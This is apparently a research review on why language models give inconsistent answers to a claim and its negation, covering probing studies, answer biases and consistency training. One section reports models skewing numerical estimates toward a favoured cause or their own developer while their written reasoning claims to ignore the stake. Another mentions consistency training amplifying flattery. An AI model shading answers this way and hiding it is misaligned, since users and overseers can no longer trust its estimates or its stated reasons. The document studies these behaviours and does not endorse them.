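*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used more natural sentences, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___", and compared the model's support for a right and a wrong word. Six open models favored the right word in 92% to 97% of the plain sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, which is close to chance. Adding "not" shifted support toward the right word in at least 95% of the pairs, though often not far enough to change which word the model favored. If "not" had no effect, the models would have favored the same word in both sentences and got fewer than 10% of the negated ones right.

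Zhou and colleagues trace the shortfall to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "amphibian". Blocking that attention raised accuracy on negated sentences to between 64% and 69%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the layer was chosen for its accuracy on the same sentences. The shortcut seems to form during pretraining. In copies of OLMo 2, an open model, saved during pretraining, accuracy on negated sentences fell sharply early on, then partly recovered and levelled off.

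The two studies reach different conclusions about how models arrive at an alternative answer. Zhou and colleagues find that models mainly build a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not a gas" promotes "solid". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* finds that they suppress the original answer and promote a default answer from the same category, such as "Paris" for capitals. The findings may differ because of the questions used, since "not a gas" leaves only a few alternatives, whereas "not Madrid" leaves thousands.

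Training on denials could also teach a model the claims they deny. Learning to predict "The mayor was not arrested" strengthens the link between the mayor and "arrested", and a model with a weak grasp of "not" could learn that link without learning the denial. Zhou and colleagues cite an observation by Mann and colleagues (2025) that "not X" makes X more accessible to a model, but that concerns denials in the prompt. A direct test would train separate copies of one model on documents that affirm an invented claim, deny it or never mention it, then ask each copy about the claim and its complement. If the copy trained on denials accepted the claim more often than the copy that never saw it, the denials would have taught it the claim.

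### Habits of saying "yes" or "no"

If assistant training creates a habit of favouring "yes" or "no", pretrained models should lack that habit, and which answer a trained model favours should depend on the developer's data. Rewards for agreeable answers would favour "yes", while training to refuse harmful requests might favour "no". Reasoning should weaken either habit by giving the model more evidence about the particular claim.

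*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on what follows from uncertain statements, with reasoning switched off where possible, and found strong answer biases in small models. In one prompt, the model is told that Savir must be at the party and asked, "Is it true that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" In another, it is asked whether this is false. Even on the plain questions, which contain no negation, Qwen3 (0.6B) was right 99.7% of the time when the answer was "yes" and 3.0% of the time when it was "no", so negation can't be the cause of that gap.

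The biases were generally weaker in larger models, but their direction changed within one model family. Hasan and colleagues measure bias as accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" minus accuracy on the rest. Qwen3's bias was +0.84 at 0.6 billion parameters, +0.28 at 8 billion, −0.39 at 14 billion and −0.17 at 32 billion. Models in a family usually share much of their training, so a simple preference copied from the training text or the raters would be unlikely to change direction with model size.

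Some of the bias towards "no" in the strongest models may not be a fault. Knowing that Savir *might* be at the party doesn't settle whether he is probably there. Hasan and colleagues expect "no" to "Is it true that it is probable?" and "yes" to "Is it false that it is probable?", but "no" is a reasonable answer to both. Claude Opus 4.7 has a bias of −0.25, which comes entirely from inferences like this, where the premise doesn't settle the conclusion. On inferences that do follow, it was right 89% of the time when the answer was "yes" and 76% when it was "no", a slight lean towards "yes".

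The wording "Is it not correct that…?" sounds like a request for agreement, and capable models often treat it as one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 78.5% of questions with "incorrect" or "invalid", but on only 17.5% with "not correct" or "not valid". A score so far below 50% suggests that the model read the question differently rather than being confused by it. If "yes" is taken to mean "yes, it is correct", 82.5% of the same answers are right. Four small models did slightly better with "not", so this source of mismatch may grow as models learn more about conversation. It could affect any pair that uses "not" in a question, including the truthfulness questions of Hwang and colleagues.

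People tend to agree with survey statements whatever their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites earlier research that puts this effect at around 10%. Braun gave five assistant models tasks based on legal texts. A neutral prompt offered two options, such as "valid" and "void", while others asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards answering "no", whether that signals agreement or disagreement.

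For the "disagree" question, Braun compares the number of "no" answers with how often the model chose the second option ("void") under the neutral prompt. But "No, I don't disagree" amounts to choosing the first option. All five models answered "no" less often than they chose the first option under the neutral prompt. GPT-4o chose that option 2,129 times and answered "no" 1,476 times.

Nobody can both agree and disagree with the same statement, so the "yes" rates for the "agree" and "disagree" questions should total 100% or less. This table gives the rates for the English tasks, with totals calculated before rounding.

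| Model | First option, neutral prompt | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | Total "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 86% | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 80% | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 88% | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 52% | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 57% | 98% |

Four of the five models said "yes" too often across the pair. All five favoured the first option less when the question named only that option than when a neutral prompt listed the options. The models may have been rejecting whatever statement they saw, or the neutral prompt may have favoured the option listed first. No clear pattern appeared in German or Polish.

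Braun tested no pretrained models, so these results can't show whether assistant training caused the habits. Tjuatja and colleagues made that comparison in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), using Llama 2 before and after assistant training. The pretrained versions were more likely to change their answers when a question invited agreement. Preference training reduced this sensitivity, and instruction tuning had no clear effect. Braun points out that these questions used phrases like "wouldn't you agree", which are ambiguous in the same way as "Is it not correct?"

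In Cheung and colleagues' moral dilemmas, by contrast, Llama 3.1 preferred "no" only after assistant training. Hasan and colleagues also cite 2021 work in which language models favoured certain labels because they were common words or had appeared often or recently in the prompt. Assistant training therefore changes answer habits and sometimes adds new ones, but it isn't their only source.

### Truth directions and the word "not"

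A model could represent a claim's truth internally and still answer wrongly. To look for this, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) as input and predicts whether a statement is true. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products. The weights define a direction, and the further a statement's activations lie along it, the more likely the probe rates the statement to be true. If the probe also works on kinds of statement it wasn't trained on, researchers call the direction a truth direction.

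Marks and Tegmark found evidence for such directions in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." They made false statements by drawing wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so that a country's name alone wouldn't indicate whether a statement was true.

Burns and colleagues (2022) found a direction without labels by searching for one that gives a statement and its opposite probabilities that add up to one. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this method and a probe trained with labels, and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. For instance, the probe trained with labels failed on negated versions of its training statements.

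Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explain the failure in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that truth occupies two dimensions, one that tracks truth whatever the wording and another that reverses with negation. Let $t_A$ be the average activations of true affirmative statements minus those of false ones, and let $t_N$ be the same difference for negated statements. Then define

$$t_G = \frac{t_A+t_N}{2}, \qquad t_P = \frac{t_A-t_N}{2}.$$

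Here $t_G$ is the general truth direction and $t_P$ is the polarity direction. A probe that learns only from affirmative statements finds roughly $t_A = t_G + t_P$. On negated statements, where the true and false averages differ by $t_N = t_G - t_P$, it separates them by

$$t_A \cdot t_N = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2.$$

If $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, the probe rates true negated statements below false ones. The polarity direction $t_P$ in effect tracks whether the claim would be true without "not", so the true statement "Paris is not in Australia" falls on the same side as the false "Paris is in Australia". A classifier that accounts for both directions was 94% accurate on simple statements.

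Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tracked the general and polarity directions through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 (8B). A probe trained on affirmative statements was almost perfect on them from layer 4 onward, but from layer 4 to layer 10 it ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction about 10%. By layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. The general direction then became dominant, and the reversal disappeared. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the computation rather than a fixed property of the model.

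Other results also suggest that no single direction captures everything. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of a small Qwen model, one axis ranked a true statement above a false one 93.8% of the time, compared with 98.9% for a full linear probe. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions for arithmetic appear later than those for facts, and that telling a model to judge correctness changes the direction.

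These results help explain why models ignore negation. Early layers seem to evaluate the claim without "not", and middle layers then correct for this. But a probe can show that activations contain some information without showing that the model uses it to answer. Zhou and colleagues got better answers by blocking attention in later layers, so some models may process a negation correctly and then override the result.

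### Answers that serve a good cause

Models may also shade an answer towards an outcome they favour. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models for estimates such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentions a bet that sends money to a good cause if the estimate exceeds a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. A second version swaps the causes. The threshold is the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model should give an estimate that benefits the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 58% of the time.

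The written reasoning often concealed the influence. In one example, the bet favored the good cause only if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, wrote that it would ignore the bet, and then revised its estimate to 48, 41 and finally 36 million. A model's stated reasons are therefore poor evidence of what caused a mismatch. Claude models were less biased at higher reasoning settings. Longer reasoning was also associated with less bias in most models, but they tended to reason longer when their first estimate did not favor the good cause, which could produce the same correlation.

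This kind of bias doesn't have to break complementarity. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to both "There are more than 30 million spots" and its complement. If both prompts then mention a bet that makes "more" the good outcome, and this raises the log-odds of "more" by 0.42, the answers become 0.60 and 0.40. Both are biased, but they still add up to 1 because the bet changed $E$ and not $B$.

Complementarity fails if the reward depends on the answer's form instead of the outcome. If the good cause gets money whenever the model states a number above 0.50, both answers move to 0.60 and sum to 1.20. Complementarity also fails if the stake differs between the prompts. If only the first prompt includes the bet, the answers are 0.60 and 0.50, which sum to 1.10.

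In a more realistic test, the user mentions a possible investment in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was another company. GPT models showed no such difference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly higher probabilities for Google. Suppose a model puts the chance of a crash at 30% when the user mentions Anthropic and 35% when the user mentions OpenAI, and its probabilities of a crash and no crash add up to 100% for each company. Asking about a crash with Anthropic mentioned and about no crash with OpenAI mentioned would then give 30% and 65%, which total 95%. Betley and colleagues didn't test both an event and its negation, so it is unknown whether desirability causes any of the mismatches in earlier tests.

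### How people judge a claim and its complement

Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, holds that people judge probability by comparing the strength of evidence for a claim with the strength of evidence for its alternative:

$$P(A) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(\text{not } A)},$$

where $s$ is the support that a description brings to mind. Asking about the complement only swaps the two terms, so the probabilities add up to one even if the support is badly mistaken.

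The theory allows larger sets of claims to be incoherent, because a vague description such as "someone else" brings less to mind than a list of names. Suppose three candidates each have a support of 2, and "someone else" has a support of 3 instead of the 4 that the other two candidates have together. Each candidate then gets a probability of 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4, and each complement gets 0.6. Each candidate's probability and its complement add up to 1, but the three candidates' probabilities total 1.2.

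A model that breaks complementarity isn't following this rule with fixed support. It may be evaluating the statement in the prompt without weighing the alternative. If so, writing the opposite question first should help. It did for GPT-4, though simple subtraction could also explain that improvement.

Hasan and colleagues describe a direct comparison with people, in which Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked GPT-5 for numerical probabilities. Imannezhad and colleagues argue that its judgments are consistent, and more so than people's. Hasan and colleagues think their own results contradict this, but they tested other models, asked for "yes" or "no", and switched reasoning off where they could. Both findings could be right, since people, too, can give probabilities that add up to one and still agree too readily with survey statements.

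### The causes compared

The table leaves out the way a question can suggest an answer. It also leaves out causes specific to reward models, such as one-sided questions to raters and a preference for common words.

| Possible cause | Pattern it predicts | Effect of size and reasoning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak negation from pretraining | Totals above 1 for likely claims and below 1 for unlikely ones | Should fade with both; larger recent models do better | Strong for small models and open-ended questions; weak for the newest models' stated probabilities |
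| "Is it not…?" taken as a request for agreement | Far more "yes" answers than to "Is it false…?" | Stronger in capable models; reasoning untested | Large effect, but from one study |
| Habit of saying "yes" or "no" | Same direction for every claim, largest when evidence is weak | Usually smaller in large models; reasoning should help | Strong that habits exist; mixed on whether assistant training causes them |
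| Polarity direction in early layers | A negated statement treated like the claim without "not" | Fades in later layers of the same model | Strong that the direction exists; little that it affects answers |
| Desirable outcomes | Totals differ from 1 only if the stake rewards a form of answer or differs between prompts | No clear effect of size; reasoning may help | Strong for biased estimates; untested for complements |
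| No comparison with the alternative | Smaller mismatch when the model considers both sides | Reasoning should help | Indirect |

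## Training on paired wordings

Developers usually train a language model on one answer at a time. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows that a model trained this way can give different answers to two wordings of a question even when the training succeeds completely. Suppose half the writers in a body of text assert a claim and half deny it, and that 70% of those who assert it write formally while 70% of those who deny it write casually. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after a casual one. More data or a larger model won't close the gap, because style predicts opinion in the text.

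Something similar could happen with a claim and its negation if people mostly write statements they believe. Training on pairs is meant to prevent this by including the answers to both prompts in the same objective.

### Ways to train on a pair

The simplest method is to add the reversed question with the reversed label. If people have labelled a comment as toxic, the model learns to answer "yes" to "Is it toxic?" and "no" to "Is it non-toxic?" A model that always answers "yes" then gets half the examples wrong. The two questions must be complements, so that exactly one of them has the answer "yes". "Is it hot?" and "Is it cold?" are not complements, and reversing the label would teach the model that lukewarm water is cold because it is not hot.

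A penalty needs no labels. The usual choice is the square of the sum error,

$$\left(F(P) + F(\neg P) - 1\right)^2,$$

which a developer can calculate even for questions about 2035.

Contrastive losses train a model to favour one answer over another. The related unlikelihood loss lowers the probability of a wrong word $w$ without specifying which word should replace it. It adds $-\log(1-p(w))$ to the training loss. For "Birds cannot ___", $w$ could be "fly". The added term is 2.30 when the model gives "fly" a probability of 0.9 and 0.11 when it gives 0.1.

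In reinforcement learning, a model can answer several linked questions separately and receive one reward for the whole set. If the answers are probabilities, the reward can be higher when a bettor could guarantee less profit by betting at those odds. If the answers are verdicts, the reward can be 1 for a consistent pair and 0 for an inconsistent one.

Rewarding consistent verdicts also trains away the variation that reflects a model's uncertainty. Suppose an unsure model says "yes" to a claim in 70% of runs and to its complement in 30%. If the runs are independent, it will sometimes accept both or reject both, and it can avoid this only by always giving the same verdict on each. A consistency reward based on stated probabilities doesn't penalize answers of 0.7 and 0.3, because they sum to 1.

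### What a penalty leaves open

The penalty on the sum error moves the probabilities of a claim and its negation in the same direction by the same amount. For example, it moves 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4 whether the claim is true or false, and has no further effect because the two now sum to 1.

Training can penalize a model when the probabilities it gives a claim and its negation don't sum to 1. A model can avoid this penalty by always answering 0.5, without learning anything about negation. If it can't distinguish a claim from its negation, it gives both the same probability $p$, so its penalty is $(2p-1)^2$, which is zero at $p = 0.5$.

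A model can also avoid the penalty while being confidently wrong. It could give 0.99 to a false claim and 0.01 to its negation, or say "yes" to every sentence without "not" and "no" to every sentence with it.

Labels rule out these solutions. Let $t$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and add the term

$$\left(F(P)-t\right)^2 + \left(F(\neg P)-(1-t)\right)^2.$$

The table gives both terms for a claim that is false.

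| Answers for $P$ and $\neg P$ | Penalty | Labelled term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 0 | 0.0002 |

Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8 for a claim and its negation are slightly incoherent because they don't sum to 1, but they are far more useful than a constant 0.5. The penalty wrongly ranks the constant 0.5 higher, while the labelled term correctly ranks it lower.

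The labelled term and the penalty don't conflict in the long run. If a model can't tell a group of claims apart and 70% of them are true, the labelled term is lowest on average when the model gives each claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.3, which sum to one. Unlimited labels on both wordings would therefore be enough without the penalty. The penalty helps because labels are scarce and it also works on pairs whose answers nobody knows.

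### Early experiments

Researchers used penalties like this before chat models existed. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, trained BERT to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A, so they penalised the model for judging contradiction differently when the sentences were swapped. They also penalised broken chains of inference, such as failing to conclude that A contradicts C when A entails B and B contradicts C. These rules raise the same training problem as rules about negated questions.

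In one run, Li, Gupta and colleagues tested 100,000 pairs of image captions in both orders. With the penalties, the share of pairs that the model called a contradiction in only one order fell from 16.1% to 1.3%, and accuracy on labelled test sets hardly changed. But the share of "neutral" answers rose from 60% to 84%. Many of these were probably right, since the captions were random sentences on the same topic. However, a model that always answers "neutral" never breaks the rules, and Li, Gupta and colleagues note that without any labels, the penalties can push every prediction to "neutral". Among the pairs that the model still called a contradiction in at least one order, the share that got that answer in only one order fell from 60% to 24%.

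*Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini et al., 2021) applied the unlikelihood loss to Wikipedia sentences that a program had negated. BERT received "Humans have a rational soul" followed by "Humans do not have a rational ___", and the loss lowered the probability of "soul". Another loss kept BERT's predictions for sentences without negation close to those it made before this training.

Training lowered BERT's average top-answer error rate across four sets of negated facts from 9.0% to 3.9%, without reducing its accuracy on the original facts. For "Charles Nodier did not die in ___", its top answer changed from "Paris" to "vain", which completes an idiom instead of naming a place. The training also raised accuracy on a small set of entailment problems with negation from 65.5% to 74.5%, but added less than two percentage points on two larger sets. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that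 fine-tuning on so much entailment data made BERT forget what it had learned about negation.

Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, used a less direct method. They trained models to predict whether the next sentence in a text would contain a negation, and whether one sentence naturally followed another. This improved results on questions about negated passages by 1.8% to 9.1%, although combining the two tasks didn't always help.

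Contrast-consistent search, the method that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find truth directions without labels, trains a probe and leaves the language model unchanged. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probe's outputs for a statement and its opposite, the loss is

$$\left(p^+ + p^- - 1\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The second term equals 0.25 when the probe always outputs 0.5, which rules out that solution. Burns and colleagues also subtract each wording's average activations from the activations for that wording, so that the probe can't simply detect the wording.

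A probe could still score well on this loss by tracking any other property that one statement in each pair has and its opposite lacks. "A typical Conservative would agree with this" could fit as well as "this is true". A perfect score also stays perfect if all the probe's answers are reversed, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". A few labelled examples would settle that, but they wouldn't prove that the direction represents truth. The failures to generalise that Levinstein and Herrmann found would be expected if the probe had found some other property.

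### Penalties with and without labels

Dragonevskiy tested a penalty on the probabilities a model gives to a claim and its negation. The main model was Qwen2.5 (1.5B), and the claims were about invented objects and real facts, such as capitals and the heights of mountains. Every run trained the model to answer factual questions correctly. Some runs added a penalty equal to the bettor's guaranteed profit on each pair, which is half the absolute sum error. These runs also penalised the model for giving a claim different probabilities when it was posed as a yes-or-no question in Russian and as a true-or-false question in English.

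In the first experiment, the pairs themselves had no labels. Training on factual questions alone made the model more accurate but less coherent, with the median profit on new pairs rising from 0.237 to 0.331. Adding the penalties cut the profit to 0.003, but in two of the four runs, accuracy fell to chance on questions that require chaining two comparisons, such as working out from "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C" that A is taller than C. Dragonevskiy found both of the expected failures, answers of 0.5 to everything and confident answers unrelated to the truth, despite the labels on other questions.

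The next experiment added labels to the pairs about real facts and weakened the penalties. A follow-up used the labels without the penalties.

| Training of Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | Median profit from negation | Average profit from format | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55.3% |
| Factual questions | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% |
| Factual questions and labelled pairs | 0.118 | 0.137 | not reported |
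| Factual questions, labelled pairs and penalties | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% |

The training in the third row amounts to adding reversed wordings with reversed labels. It more than halved the negation gap but left a median sum error of about 0.24. Some of that error may come from the invented objects, which had no labels. Adding the penalties nearly eliminated the gap, and only the penalties reduced the difference between formats.

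Eight of the ten runs with labels and penalties met the standard for stability. The labels may not fully explain this, because the experiment also tested saved versions of each model during training and kept the best one, which would have discarded versions that had begun to collapse. The weaker penalties weren't essential, since four runs at the original strength also stayed accurate on average.

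The method also worked on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, where the median profit from negation fell from 0.086 to almost zero. The average fell only from 0.221 to 0.076, however. An average profit of 0.076 corresponds to an average sum error of about 0.15, so a minority of pairs must still have had large gaps.

With the same settings, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was less stable. Its median gap disappeared, but one of four runs ended with 51% accuracy on facts. Weaker penalties prevented this in two further runs, and more weight on the labels prevented it in two others. Even before training, this model gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for most claims. An agreement bias barely shows at those extremes, so a small gap at this model size may reflect overconfidence.

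### Getting "not" to change the answer

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* compares four training methods on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They include ordinary fine-tuning on replacement answers, the unlikelihood loss, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another.

The fourth, a new method called ALiT, strengthens the effect that "not" already has on the model. In the simplified example from earlier, "not" subtracts 3 from an answer's log-odds, so an answer that starts at 4 ends at 1 and the model still accepts it. ALiT increases this change until another answer leads by a margin that depends on the original lead. If the margin is half the original lead, the target is −2, so the change has to double from 3 to 6. The model then trains on the resulting probabilities, while another loss term discourages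 changes to its answers when there is no negation.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 (12B) on questions from one dataset. The table shows its results on five others.

| Training | Changed its answer | New answer of the right type | Variety of answers | Accuracy without negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% | 37.2% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% | 37.4% |
| Unlikelihood | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% | 37.4% |
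| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% | 36.6% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% | 37.2% |

DPO has the best result in the first column, but nearly half of its new answers were the wrong type, such as something other than a city when the question asked about capitals. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model a few stock replies. When the model's most frequent reply was the one it had to avoid, it changed its answer only 18.8% of the time, down from 34.2% before fine-tuning. ALiT avoided both problems, though it depends on "not" already having some effect on the model's answers.

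These results concern whether the answer changes, which is a weaker requirement than complementarity. A model could switch from "yes" to "no" on every negated question and still assign a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 1.3 instead of 1.

### Rewards for forecasts

Rewarding accurate forecasts might be a safer way to make them coherent, since perfectly accurate probabilities for a claim and its negation would sum to 1. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 (8B) by reinforcement learning on about 52,000 open-ended questions based on news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The reward for a yes-or-no forecast depended only on its squared error.

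They then ran the consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues. The average arbitrage violation fell by 15% across all the checks and by 75% on questions joined by "and", but it rose by 46% on negation, from 0.043 to 0.063. The measure that allows for noise also got worse on negation, by 37%. Negation may have worsened because most of the training questions asked for a name or a place, so the model had little practice with a statement and its opposite. Together with the rise in Dragonevskiy's runs without penalties, this suggests that training for accuracy doesn't reliably close the negation gap.

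Andrews cites the overall improvement as evidence that training can make forecasts more coherent, and proposes using the bettor's guaranteed profit as a penalty. The main argument for this penalty is that it covers every relation among the events in the set, unlike a list of separate checks.

Using a larger set of events also rules out a constant answer of 0.5. But if exactly one of four outcomes must happen, a model could still give each a probability of 0.25 regardless of the evidence, so training needs a measure of accuracy as well as the coherence penalty. Andrews accepts this and presents coherence as an addition to other training signals.

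Andrews suggests including several descriptions of the same problem, so that sensitivity to wording counts as incoherence. Andrews also suggests having a second model search for questions that expose violations. Dragonevskiy tried a small version of this search. A small network received four genuine pairs and four decoys, in which the second statement did not negate the first, and had to find the pairs it could profit from. It learned to put 75% of its stake on the genuine pairs. Training the language model against this network nearly eliminated the negation gap. The model's accuracy was 83.6% on facts but averaged only 73.5% on chained comparisons.

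Andrews and Sarkar suggest using this profit as a reward for a whole set of answers in reinforcement learning. A computer can calculate it exactly, so it doesn't depend on a reward model's judgment. They haven't trained a model this way.

### Consistency as a general goal

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models for consistency more generally. Many faults don't show in a single answer. For example, praise for an essay may look reasonable until the model condemns the same essay for a user who dislikes it. Checking whether two answers agree is also easier than writing a correct one, so language models could check large numbers of pairs. Pres and colleagues hope training on many kinds of consistency would generalise to new kinds, as instruction tuning generalises to new instructions.

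Some changes to a prompt, such as a paraphrase or a mention of the user's opinion, should leave the answer the same. Others should change it in a predictable way. Negation is one of these, because a probability of $p$ should become $1-p$. The cited studies on training chat models to resist biasing cues are about keeping the answer the same, whereas training on a claim and its negation requires the answer to change. A model that learned to ignore differences in phrasing too broadly might also ignore "not".

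Pres and colleagues propose that a model should give contradictory answers to statements that contradict each other. This rule works for complements, where exactly one statement is true, but it could penalise a model that correctly answers "false" to two contraries, which can both be false.

A model trained for consistency could avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious to say anything useful. One recommended remedy is to combine consistency training with ordinary training. The model could also become consistently wrong. In work by Africa and Mani (2026), consistency training amplified flattery in models that researchers had set up to study the problem.

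### A reward model that works against consistency

Reinforcement learning can also make a consistent model inconsistent if the reward model treats two prompts differently. Demir, Shen and colleagues studied this in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), using about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. They found that standard reinforcement learning improved responses overall but widened the quality gap between demographic groups. Their study doesn't cover negation.

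GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and compares their rewards with one another. This removes any constant that the reward model adds to every response to that prompt, but it leaves the differences between their rewards in place. If the reward model scores a warm tone higher when the prompt names one group and a plain list higher when it names another, the language model learns to answer the two prompts differently.

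The same thing could happen with a reward model that favours "yes". In the earlier example, the pull towards the truth, $E$, is 0.5 and the pull towards "yes", $B$, is 0.75. For a true claim, "yes" therefore beats "no" by 1.25 points on the original question and by 0.25 on its complement. Training a language model on each prompt separately would teach it to say "yes" to both, and a consistency penalty would then have to counteract the reward.

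One of the remedies that Demir and colleagues study averages a response's reward with the reward of its counterpart under the other prompt. They use it to swap words such as "she" and "he", but it could be adapted to negation. The counterpart of "yes" to a question $Q$ is "no" to its complement $Q^c$. With $r$ as the reward, the margin of "yes" over "no" on $Q$ becomes

$$\frac{r(Q,\text{yes})+r(Q^c,\text{no})}{2}-\frac{r(Q,\text{no})+r(Q^c,\text{yes})}{2} = \frac{(B+E)-(B-E)}{2} = E.$$

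The bias towards "yes" cancels, as do any constants for the two prompts, and the right answer scores 0.5 higher than the wrong one on both questions. Demir and colleagues report that their methods reduced differences between groups while preserving quality. Whether the adapted version would work as well on negated questions is unknown.

### How far the improvements extend

A useful correction should work on new topics and new kinds of negation, even when the model is asked about a claim and its negation separately. It should also not make the model less accurate.

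The evidence that this training helps on new topics is fairly good. ALiT's gains carried over to five datasets outside its training data, some of which included questions about pictures. Dragonevskiy's test is easier because its new statements came from the same templates as the training statements.

New kinds of negation are the weakest point. Dragonevskiy trained models on a Russian phrase meaning "it is not the case that" and tested them on one meaning "it is false that". For Phi-3.5-mini, the median profit with the new phrase was 0.005 with the penalties and 0.126 without them. This is a large improvement, though the profit with the familiar phrase was almost zero. Both phrases negate a whole sentence from the outside, so the result is little evidence of how well the training works on "non-toxic", "avoid" or a "not" in the middle of a question. ALiT's benchmark uses the same four forms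 throughout ("not", "n't", "never" and "by no means").

These tests show the model only one wording at a time, so the improvements hold when the two are asked separately. But Dragonevskiy read probabilities from the first token of the answer, and a model that reasons first or writes out a percentage might behave differently.

Accuracy held in most runs that combined a penalty with labels. ALiT lowered Gemma's average on four general tests only from 78.0% to 77.7%.

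Some corrections avoid these risks by leaving the model as it is:

- Moving the two answers to the nearest coherent pair raised the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen's accuracy on negation pairs from 52.7% to 61.2%, but the same adjustment lowered its accuracy on paraphrases from 50.0% to 46.8%.
- Asking both questions in one prompt doesn't help someone who asks only one of them.
- ArbitrageForecaster needs extra queries to combine the forecasts for a question and its negation.
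- DINCO has to generate and check rival answers before it can correct a model's confidence.
- DeFrame takes four calls to revise an answer.

Training takes extra compute once but adds none to each later question, which makes it attractive for a judge that grades millions of responses. However, none of these experiments involved training an LLM judge on reversed grading questions or a reward model on reversed prompts. Dragonevskiy's largest model has 7 billion parameters, so it is also unclear whether penalties on negation would help the leading models, whose gaps are already small when they can calculate the answer.

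For a reward model, the equivalent penalty would be the square of the sum of the "yes" margins on a question and its complement. That sum is $2B$, so the penalty directly targets the pull towards "yes". It would not be enough on its own, because it is also zero for a model that gives every response the same score and for one that prefers the wrong answer by the same amount on both questions. Training on human choices between "yes" and "no" for both wordings would rule out these solutions, provided the raters understood what "no" means as an answer to a negated question.
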